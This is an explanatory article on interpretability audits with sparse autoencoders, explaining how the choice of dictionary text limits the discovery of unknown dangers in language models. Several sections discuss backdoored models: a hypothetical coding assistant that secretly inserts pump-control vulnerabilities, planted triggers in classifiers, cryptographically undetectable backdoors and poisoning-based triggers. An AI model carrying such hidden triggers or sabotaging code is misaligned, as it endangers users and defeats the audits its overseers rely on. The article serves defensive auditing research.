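# Choosing the text for interpretability audits when the dangerous inputs are unknown

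## How a feature dictionary is built and where an audit must choose text

An interpretability audit examines a trained AI model's internal computation as well as its answers. Auditors use it to search for behaviour that ordinary testing may miss, such as a fault that appears only under rare conditions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, compute with long lists of numbers, which auditors need to turn into terms that people can check. One common way to do this is with a dictionary of features, which researchers learn from the numbers a model produces while it processes a body of text. Someone has to choose that text, and choose text again at two later steps, usually without knowing which inputs are dangerous.

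### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The explanation they favour is superposition. On this account, a model represents more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, even though the directions cannot all be perpendicular. This works only if most concepts are absent from most text, because overlapping directions would interfere if they were active together.

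If that picture is right, each activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, and the task is to recover the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this. Its learned set of directions is the dictionary. A feature is one of those directions, together with the strength at which it fires on each token; some papers use the word latent for the same thing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built such dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In slightly simplified notation, their SAE computes

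$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is an activation and $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary. The vector $e_i$ and the number $b_i$ determine when feature $i$ fires, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $f_i(x)$ is either zero or a positive strength. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets to make the following quantity small:

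$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features that fire and so favours explanations that use few of them. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, prevents training from reducing the penalty merely by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for sparsity. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over activations from the training text, which here means the text someone has chosen for training the dictionary, not the text on which a developer trained the model itself. Many newer dictionaries drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest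 features, a design known as TopK.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on a middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An auditor could not have read the remaining variance, up to 35%, from the features.

### The auditor's three choices

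An auditor must first choose the text used to train the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues used text similar to parts of the data Anthropic used to train Sonnet. It included no images and no passages in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format in which people use the model. They list this as a superficial limitation and say they would like to include more representative data.

Once the dictionary is built, the auditor runs the model on inspection prompts and records which features fire. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions about itself and discarded any feature that also fired on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts, though the team warned that such a feature can fire without the model having any malicious goal. The features that fire most strongly also may not be the ones that most affect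 the answer. On a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the feature for the Los Angeles Lakers ranked 70th by strength and the one for California 97th, although both were among the five whose removal most affected the answer. Attribution, which estimates each feature's effect on a chosen answer, was a far more reliable way to find such features in this example, though the team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked. To use attribution, the auditor must already have an answer to explain.

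Training produces each feature as a direction without a name. To name it, someone collects labelling examples, the passages that fire it most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues automated this step with a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced. A language model writes a description from sample passages, then uses it to predict how strongly the feature will fire in other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their features with passages from the 20 inputs in the dictionary's training data that fired each feature most strongly. When auditors reuse the training text this way, gaps in it carry over into the labels.

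A hypothetical case shows how an audit can miss a danger at each step. A company's coding assistant writes sound software, except that when a request involves controlling water pumps, it adds a vulnerability that could let an outsider take over the pump. The auditors don't know this. If they train the dictionary on news and encyclopaedia articles, the text may never produce the activation that accompanies the flaw, in which case training has no examples from which to learn a feature for it. The flaw would then appear, if at all, as a mix of general features for code and machinery.

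Suppose the training text did include industrial control code, and the dictionary has the feature. The auditors run the model on prompts about bombs, fraud and self-harm. None of the prompts mentions a pump, so the feature stays at zero. To think of including pumps, the auditors would already have to guess where the danger lay, and any choice of text has this circularity. Even if a prompt does activate the feature, they may still miss the danger. If they label the feature using a newspaper archive, the passages that activate it most strongly are reports on municipal waterworks. They label it "water supply", and a reader scanning thousands of labels for signs of trouble passes over it.

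### Why a rare concept may get no feature

The training objective is an average over tokens, and the number of features is fixed. If a concept is present on a share $p$ of the training tokens, and a dedicated feature would lower the loss on those tokens by $g$ after its sparsity cost, the feature lowers the average loss by roughly $p\cdot g$. Training tends to place its $F$ features where this product is largest. A feature for a concept present on one token in a billion might lower the loss on each such token ten times as much as a feature for a concept present on one token in a million, but it would still lower the average loss only a hundredth as much. A feature for a concept absent from the training text would not lower the average loss at all. This estimate ignores interactions between features and the imperfections of training, but it gives the direction of the effect.

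Templeton and colleagues measured the effect in Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 single-word names each of chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, and counted how often each name occurred in a stand-in for the dictionary's training text. To test whether a concept had a feature, they ran a prompt containing it, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, had Sonnet describe what each responds to, and asked a human rater whether any description singled out the concept. Elements that occurred often in the text almost always had a feature, unlike those that occurred rarely or not at all.

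In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features. A feature counted as alive if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, which left about 12 million alive and put the threshold at slightly less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to be more likely than not to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, which is about eighty times as many as the largest dictionary had.

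Larger dictionaries include features for rarer concepts, but some of their additional features only divide common concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their 1-million-feature dictionary, two in the 4-million-feature dictionary and eleven in the largest. They think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that finding them all with current methods would take much more computation than training the model did. Building a dictionary so large that the choice of text stops mattering is therefore impractical.

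It is harder to tell from these results how much an auditor could gain by choosing different text. The dictionary's training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a name that was rare in one was rare in the other. Sonnet may form only a faint direction for a rare name, in which case no choice of dictionary text will produce a clean feature. Or the direction may exist but appear too rarely in the dictionary's training data, which an auditor could fix by choosing other text. The London boroughs give some evidence that Sonnet can have the information even when the dictionary lacks a feature for it. Sonnet could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the team found features in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. To separate the two causes, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the dictionary's text, as later work on refusal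 did.

A dictionary with no feature for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", firing together, would pick out New York City. Features also transfer to unfamiliar formats. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on pictures of the bridge, although the training text contained no pictures. This is encouraging for an auditor whose text differs in form from what users type, but it is weaker evidence about subjects missing from the auditor's text, because the training text did mention the bridge.

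### Two dictionaries from the same text

An auditor who wants to know whether a new training text improved the dictionary will naturally compare the features before and after. The comparison needs a control, because dictionaries differ even when the text is identical. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, so as to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by the encoder vectors ($e_i$ above) and once by the decoder vectors ($d_i$). A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

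Only 30% of features were shared between seeds in a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. In a dictionary of 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Some of the unmatched features were intelligible. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature from another seed fired on word fragments, often in foreign languages.

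If an auditor adds chemistry text, retrains once and finds a toxin feature that the old dictionary lacked, the new random seed alone may explain the difference. A fair test would be to train several dictionaries with the chemistry text and several without it, then compare how often the feature appears.

The 30% figure depends on the dictionary and how it is trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries, after longer training, and with the sparsity penalty in place of TopK. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries with suitable design choices, but their measure is an average correlation between paired features, which can be high even when many pairs miss a strict cutoff. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of about 16,000 features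 on GPT-2, an old and small model. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing with another seed, by a looser test that compares only decoder directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also studied what the unstable features do, defining these as features that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing them barely harmed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency. Together, the unstable features spanned a region of activation space that did recur from seed to seed, which suggests that each run divides the same region differently.

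This is reassuring for most uses of a dictionary, but less so for an audit, because a feature that matters on one token in a million can barely change an average over all tokens, however large its effect on that one token. The automatic descriptions of unstable features also tend to involve substrings, capital letters and punctuation, which can serve as triggers, meaning input patterns that switch on behaviour a model otherwise does not show.

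### More text of the same kind

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much a larger sample helps with both problems. They ran FineWeb, a large collection of web text, through three open models and trained dictionaries on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations. They compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, using the same 0.7 criterion as Paulo and Belrose. In the table, BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and ReLU is the design with a sparsity penalty.

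| Model and dictionary | Shared with reference, 5M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The individual features were still changing at 50 million activations, long after reconstruction had come close to the reference. For one BatchTopK setting on Qwen3-8B, the smallest sample already scored 98.4% on a measure of how well the model predicts text from rebuilt activations, against 98.9% for the reference. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that a particular feature is present. The shared fraction is unlikely to reach 100% even with enough data, because changing the seed alone changes some of the features.

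Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data converges on the same features as one trained on all of it. One condition is that a single best set of features exists, which the seed results give some reason to doubt. Another is that both runs draw on the same population of activations with the same weighting. Every sample in their experiments comes from one stream of web text, so they test only the effect of adding more text of the same kind. Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover text of a new kind.

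A larger sample of the same stream leaves $p$ unchanged. It helps with concepts that the stream contains but a small sample happens to miss. A concept that occurs on one token in a billion has a roughly even chance of not appearing in 500 million tokens. Once it does appear, it still competes for a feature at a frequency of one in a billion. Adding a collection of chemistry papers raises $p$ for everything in chemistry, and so changes which concepts get features. Because $F$ is fixed, other subjects then get fewer features, and the auditor has to decide which subjects can lose them.

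## Does choosing the text repeat the guess made in writing test prompts?

An auditor who decides which subjects deserve features is guessing where the danger lies. Red-teamers, the testers who write prompts meant to provoke a model into misbehaving, have to guess too, and they don't need a dictionary to do it. If both are making the same guess, a dictionary adds little to ordinary testing. The argument that they are runs as follows:

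1. A dictionary has a feature for a dangerous behaviour only if its training text produces the activations that accompany the behaviour, and produces them often enough.
2. Text chosen without the danger in mind will almost never do this, so the auditor has to guess what the behaviour concerns.
3. Anyone who can make that guess can also write a prompt that provokes the behaviour.
4. Therefore, a dictionary reveals only dangers that test prompts would have revealed anyway.

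The conclusion follows if the three premises hold without exception, but each fails at least slightly. How useful a dictionary is to an auditor depends on how far each premise fails.

### Two models with the same dictionary

The first premise has an exact version. Let $T$ be the probability distribution from which the auditor draws training text, and let $R$ be a set of inputs that has zero probability under $T$. An input here means everything the model has read up to a given token, since the activation depends on all of it. Suppose that model $M$ is harmless, that model $M'$ does something dangerous on inputs in $R$, and that the two compute identical activations on every input outside $R$. Write $a_M(x)$ for the activation of $M$ on input $x$, $\theta$ for the numbers that dictionary training adjusts, and $\ell$ for the loss on one activation. Then for every $\theta$,

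$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\left[\ell(a_M(x),\theta)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\left[\ell(a_{M'}(x),\theta)\right]$$

because both averages run over the same activations. If the two training runs also use the same random seed and the same order of text, they take identical steps and end with the same dictionary. Nobody can then tell from the dictionary which model it came from. With different seeds the dictionaries will differ, as two dictionaries of a single model do, but the differences contain no information about $R$. More features or longer training would not help.

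This result covers only the dictionary. An auditor who ran $M'$ on an inspection prompt from $R$ might see the dictionary reconstruct the activation badly, or see an unusual mixture of features fire. But if the inspection prompts and labelling examples also come from $T$, the auditor will get the same readings and the same labels for both models. The result doesn't apply to methods that read the weights directly, because the two models' weights differ.

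Dangerous inputs usually have a nonzero probability in real training text, but the result also applies to any finite sample that contains nothing from $R$. Even a few inputs from $R$ would rarely be enough to produce a feature.

### Random prompts miss rare inputs too

A tester who draws $n$ prompts at random, each with a probability $p$ of falling in $R$, will hit $R$ at least once with probability

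$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one prompt in a million falls in $R$, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including one. The tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance. If $p$ is zero, no number of prompts is enough, just as no amount of text from $T$ is enough for the dictionary.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in a million falls in $R$, a billion queries would include about a thousand that do.

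Testers can learn something even from prompts that fail. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so each query $x_i$ has an elicitation probability $p_i$, the share of its answers that show the bad behaviour. The chance of at least one bad answer is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, which reduces to the formula above when every $p_i$ equals $p$. Jones and colleagues measure $p_i$ for each query in a small test set and extrapolate from the ten highest values to larger sets, assuming that $-\log(-\log p)$ for the worst query rises linearly with $\log n$. In tests of misuse, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest $p_i$ among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

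The forecast assumes that testers and users draw queries from the same distribution, and that risk rises gradually towards the worst queries. A model trained to behave normally until it meets a trigger may show no warning signs on prompts without the trigger, leaving no trend to extend.

Dictionary training can cover far more text than random prompting because nobody has to read or grade the model's answers. An auditor can use hundreds of millions of tokens. If inputs in $R$ make up one token in a million, a sample of 500 million tokens will contain about 500 of them. That frequency is well above the roughly one in 12 million at which names became likely to have a feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary. This weakens the premise that text chosen without the danger in mind will miss it. But volume helps only if the danger occurs in bulk text. A request to a coding assistant,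 followed by a flawed answer, may be absent from the web even if it is common among users.

### Documents about a danger and prompts that provoke it

A red-team prompt has to make the model misbehave. Training text only has to activate the representation that the model uses when it misbehaves, which may be much easier. Consider again the hypothetical coding assistant that adds a vulnerability whenever a request involves controlling water pumps. A tester who suspects a problem with infrastructure might ask for code to run power grids, dams and traffic lights, and see nothing wrong. An auditor with the same vague suspicion could add a library of engineering manuals to the training text. If one manual in a hundred discusses pumps, a thousand manuals will include at least one such discussion with a probability of 99.996%, although the auditor never thought of pumps. (The dictionary would need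 more than one discussion to form a feature, but a library of that size would contain about ten manuals on the subject, each with many mentions.)

The difference is larger when the trigger is arbitrary. Suppose the assistant adds the vulnerability only when the request contains a certain meaningless string. No document about infrastructure or computer security contains the string, and a tester has almost no chance of typing it by accident. But the model still has to write the flawed code, and it may use the same internal representation of security flaws that it uses when it reads about them. The auditor could then use articles on software vulnerabilities to find a feature that fires as the model writes the flaw, without knowing anything about the string.

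So an auditor can choose useful text from a guess too vague for a test prompt, which weakens the third premise. How much this helps depends on how the auditor then uses the features. A feature for pumps fires on harmless manuals as well as on sabotaged code, and its label doesn't show that the model treats pumps differently. A feature for security flaws is more suggestive, but many models will have one because they were trained on text about security flaws. To learn that this model uses the feature when it shouldn't, the auditor has to see it fire on an innocent request. That takes an inspection prompt containing the trigger, so the auditor still has to guess, but when writing inspection prompts rather than when choosing the training text.

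An auditor could avoid that second guess by running the dictionary on real queries after release and waiting for a user to hit $R$. A dictionary suits this better than a list of test prompts because the auditor only needs to recognise the activation when it occurs. By then, the model may already have caused harm. The approach also works only if the model uses the same representation for reading about a danger and for causing it, which an auditor would need to check for each case.

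### Early tests on image classifiers

The formal argument assumes that inputs in $R$ have nothing in common with other inputs. But real networks reuse features, so a dictionary may describe an unfamiliar input well enough with features it learned elsewhere, in which case the first premise is too strong. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a small example. Balogh penalized the dictionary during training for responding unevenly to certain kinds of change in the input. The weakest responses improved in relative terms, including for kinds of change left out of training. Balogh leaves open whether the improvement helps in actual use.

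If inputs share features, then training a dangerous behaviour into a model may also alter its activations on ordinary inputs, and an auditor could notice this difference between $M$ and $M'$ without ever finding $R$. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this on image classifiers, before researchers built dictionaries for large language models. They gathered 24 networks with known anomalies and 12 normal networks that differed only in their random seeds. They then ran 50 ordinary photographs through every network and applied five methods that turn a network's internal processing into a picture. Four mark the parts of a photograph that most influenced the network's answer. The fifth, Caricatures, generates a new image to show what a layer responds to in the photograph. An anomalous network counted as detected if its pictures differed from the normal networks' pictures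 more, on average, than any normal network's pictures did.

Each method detected at least nine of the ten networks with stark anomalies, such as training on very noisy images. The other 14 networks had subtler faults, most of which barely affected performance on standard photographs:

| Method | Backdoored (of 6) | Trained with a misleading cue (of 4) | Trained on blurred faces (of 1) | Trained without one class (of 3) |
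|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures detected all six backdoored networks although none of the 50 photographs contained a trigger. This counts against the circularity argument, because nobody had to guess the trigger to learn that something was wrong. But as Denain and Steinhardt point out, the test was easy. Half of the backdoors came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would need. The comparison also depended on a set of nearly identical normal networks, which an auditor of a new language model won't have.

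Caricatures also provided little information about what the trigger was. When Denain and Steinhardt supplied 40 images with the trigger and 40 without, the method was close to chance at telling them apart in most of the layers they examined. Integrated Gradients, by contrast, separated the two sets almost perfectly, but it had detected only one backdoored network in six without trigger images. In a real audit, someone would have to think of the failing inputs before any method could recognise them.

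No method detected the networks trained without one class, such as backpacks. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a class barely changes the learned features because most classes share them. Shared features help a dictionary describe unfamiliar inputs, but they can also make a faulty model look normal on familiar ones.

A year later, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) directly stated the problem of choosing data. They observed that interpretability tools had found few previously unknown bugs, partly because most tools analyse a model on a particular dataset and can show only how it handles the features in that dataset. If a user already has data that makes the model fail, looking at the model's answers may work as well as using the tool.

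To test this, they planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were small patches pasted into a picture, four were visual styles that covered the whole picture, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. For example, a photograph with a fork in it made the network answer "cicada" about 31% of the time. The team first tried 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer, on images that contained a patch trigger. Even with these images, which an auditor would lack, most of the methods struggled to find the patch more accurately than a simple edge detector.

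The team then tried nine tools that synthesise inputs without a dataset. Each starts with a random image or an image generator and adjusts it step by step until the network gives a chosen answer, in the hope that the result will resemble the trigger. The team showed the results to 1,000 participants, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. For every trigger, participants had to identify it from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool brought the average success rate above 50%, and none worked in general for the style triggers.

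These tools don't require an auditor to guess the dangerous input, but they do require a guess about the dangerous output. The team ran each tool on the class that the trigger produced, and gave participants a list that included the correct trigger. An auditor looking for an unknown danger would have neither the class nor the list. Casper and colleagues add that triggers trained into a model tend to be unusually strong associations, so real bugs may be harder to find.

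A competition the next year tested part of this. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry beat the earlier best of 49% on the same 12 triggers. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers by any means they liked, knowing only that each was a natural feature of photographs. Two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Finding triggers that nobody had disclosed is better evidence than a multiple-choice score.

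Angus Nicolson's method, one of the two, still relied on a list of candidates. It used a language model to generate words related to each of the classifier's classes, measured how strongly each word's concept affected the network, and subtracted the effect on a normal network. It would have missed any trigger that wasn't on the list. The list was broad enough to cover the object triggers because they were common objects, but the style triggers remained hard to find. Researchers later planted triggers in language models too. Automated testing of such models involves a similar choice of seed instructions, which tell the testing program what to look for.

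### Concepts nobody thought of and concepts the text lacks

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that dictionaries work well when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, but poorly when the researcher does. In all the disappointing results they review, the researchers had chosen the concept in advance. In one set of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that read a dictionary's features were no better than classifiers that read the model's activations directly, which is unsurprising because a dictionary's reconstruction discards some of the information in the activation. When researchers tried to make a model bring up a chosen concept, asking for it in the prompt worked better than strengthening the matching feature.

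The successes begin with an open question. Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained a dictionary on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other automated methods did. They also applied the approach to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, a case closer to auditing, and found that raters tended to prefer toxic responses and to mark down responses that emphasised environmental sustainability.

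Peng and colleagues also point out that an unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work. Once the feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept by other means and check whether the pattern holds.

If Peng and colleagues are right, the second premise is too strong, because an auditor can find a dangerous concept without having guessed it. But they call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer to the question, and such a concept may still be familiar and common in the data. A dictionary trained on headlines had features for cats and Hollywood, while one trained on speeches in the United States Congress had features for postal reform and North Dakota. They present the concepts as descriptions of the text they came from, and a concept missing from the text will be missing from the list.

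A dictionary is thus most useful when the text contains a danger that the auditor has not thought of. It lists the text's concepts without the auditor having to name them, so an auditor who would never have thought of pumps may notice a feature for pumps. If the auditor has thought of a danger that the text lacks, the remedy is to add text. The hard case is a danger that the auditor has not thought of and the text does not contain. The formal argument applies in full to this case, and Peng and colleagues' successes are not relevant to it.

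Even when the text contains the danger, the successful studies had help that an auditor may lack. Movva and colleagues had a click rate for every headline, so they knew which features to look at. The equivalent for an audit would be a record of which answers were dangerous, which nobody has if the danger is unknown. The auditor can instead read through all the features or use another signal, such as a difference between two versions of a model. Jiang and colleagues, whom Peng and colleagues cite, used dictionaries to find how the outputs of different model versions differ. But the auditor still needs prompts on which the versions behave differently.

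The gaps in the text may also persist from one audit to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a loop in which the choice of data biases the dictionary, people overinterpret its features, strong claims pass weak checks, and those claims influence the choice of the next dataset. An auditor who finds nothing about pumps and concludes that the model has no problem with them has less reason to include text about pumps next time.

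### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes cases in which a better guess about the text would not have helped, unlike the cases so far. In a hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, without the bank finding out.

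Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a checking step that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of every application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, this step overrides the classifier and approves the loan. The set $R$ then consists of all validly signed applications. If, for illustration, a random application has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of carrying a valid signature, the probability that a billion billion random tests would include any member of $R$ is about $3\times10^{-21}$.

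Choosing the tests cleverly does not help either. Most of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they do exist, no efficient procedure without the secret key can find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ, even if it can read all the weights of the backdoored classifier. An auditor could therefore include a trigger in the training text or the inspection prompts only if someone supplied it.

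A dictionary might still pick up something, because the checking step runs on every application, signed or not. The two classifiers' activations may therefore differ outside $R$ even though their answers agree. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the step from someone who reads the weights. An auditor might notice a strange computation in ordinary activations and have good reason to distrust the model, but be unable to find out what triggers the computation.

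The second construction also hides the backdoor from anyone who reads the weights. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, whose weights the training procedure draws at random and never changes. The company follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data but draws those random weights from a secretly altered distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can tell the result from an honestly trained network, even with all the weights and the training data, as long as certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Training a dictionary and inspecting its features is an efficient procedure, so it must fail on any text the auditor could produce.

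Its inventors call this a proof of concept, and it is far from a language model. Developers normally keep adjusting all of a network's weights during training, and nobody yet knows whether a backdoor of this second kind would survive that. The secrecy is also fragile, because the company activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input. An auditor who obtained one application before and after the change could recover the key by subtracting one version from the other.

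Most backdoors in research on language models are easier to recover than this. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels on training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the bad behaviour. If training on $m$ such examples produces a model that responds correctly to new triggers, a defender with $m$ examples of the same kind can learn the rule by repeating the training. If a rule is too hard for any efficient defender to learn, the attacker cannot install it in this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was built on a problem that cryptographers consider hard, both stayed at chance.

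The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem, which access to the weights does not solve and which an attacker can make harder by keeping triggers rare. Kaneko writes that in practice defenders get these examples from red-teaming or from investigating past incidents.

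## Adding text about a named hazard or specialist field

An auditor who already has a hazard in mind can add text about it to the dictionary's training text. A team at Anthropic tried this with biological weapons and described the result in the September 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of informal, preliminary findings. The team wanted features specific to bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but even the largest dictionary for that model, with 34 million features, had few of them. Its most relevant features concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs.

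The team then mixed synthetic text about bioweapons into the training text. In the new dictionary, the feature that best predicted whether a biology prompt was harmful fired on passages about modifying pathogens, and another important feature fired on passages about dispersing viral particles. Both were much closer to what the team was looking for.

The team does not report how much text it added, how many of the new features concerned bioweapons, or whether the dictionary got worse on other subjects. It also does not mention training several dictionaries with different seeds, although safety-relevant features can vary a lot between dictionaries of this model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that, by a rough count, only 7 of 22 such features in the 1-million-feature dictionary had a counterpart in the 34-million-feature one. The two dictionaries also differed in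 size, so this count does not isolate the effect of the seed. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the new bioweapons features, because they concern exactly the subject of the added text.

Anthropic had named the hazard before the experiment, when Templeton and colleagues listed the production of bioweapons among the dangerous content for which they had found features. The team also relied on knowing the hazard to pick out the new features, because this required prompts labelled as harmful or harmless. The experiment is good evidence that auditors can get more detailed features for a danger they know about, but it did not test whether they can find an unknown one.

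### How much a small addition can do

As an example with invented figures, suppose a concept appears on one token in 10 million, or 40 times in 400 million tokens of general text. The auditor adds 1 million tokens in which the concept appears once per 1,000 tokens, or 1,000 times. The concept now appears 1,040 times in 401 million tokens, or about once in 386,000. The text has grown by 0.25%, and the concept has become 26 times as frequent. By the rule of thumb that Templeton and colleagues found for Sonnet, a dictionary with a million alive features would probably have no feature for the concept before the addition and one after it.

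Concepts that appear only in the general text become about 0.25% rarer, which is negligible. But if the added text made up 90% of the mixture, those concepts would become ten times rarer. A concept that had appeared on one token in 500,000 would appear on one in 5 million, and the same dictionary would probably no longer have a feature for it.

The added text also helps with related concepts the auditor didn't think of. A related concept that starts at the same 40 appearances and occurs once per 10,000 tokens of the added text would reach 140, or about one in 2.9 million tokens. That is too rare for a dictionary with a million alive features but common enough for one with 12 million. A concept that the added text never mentions stays at 40. The calculation assumes all appearances are equally useful, but synthetic text may repeat the same few sentences, and the dictionary may then learn the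 wording rather than the concept.

### Sorting prompts with the new features

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues from the same group tested whether such features are useful in practice. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. Each classifier was a logistic regression, which gives every input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. One version used the dictionary's feature strengths as inputs, and the other used the raw activations. They trained both on synthetic prompts, then tested them on several other synthetic sets and on one set labelled "human". They ran the tests on a small research model and on Sonnet, for which they used a dictionary of 1 million features.

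Adding biology text to the dictionary's training data improved the feature-based classifier on every test set except the human-written one. On Sonnet, features did best on the synthetic sets, and raw activations did slightly better on the human-written set. The lack of improvement on the human-written set weakens the case for adding the text, because auditors care more about prompts that real people write. Some of the improvement on the other sets may also come from a shared style, since the added text, the classifier's training prompts and most of the test prompts were all synthetic.

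Features had a larger advantage over raw activations when the team translated one synthetic set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. Features scored 0.96 and raw activations 0.90 on the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is a perfect classifier and 0.5 is random guessing. The team describes the dictionary's training data as a "90% bio mix", the only indication in either report of the share of specialist text. If this means that 90% of the training text was about biology, it corresponds to the case with the large trade-off in the calculation above. The team tested the dictionary only on biology, so any loss on other subjects remains unknown.

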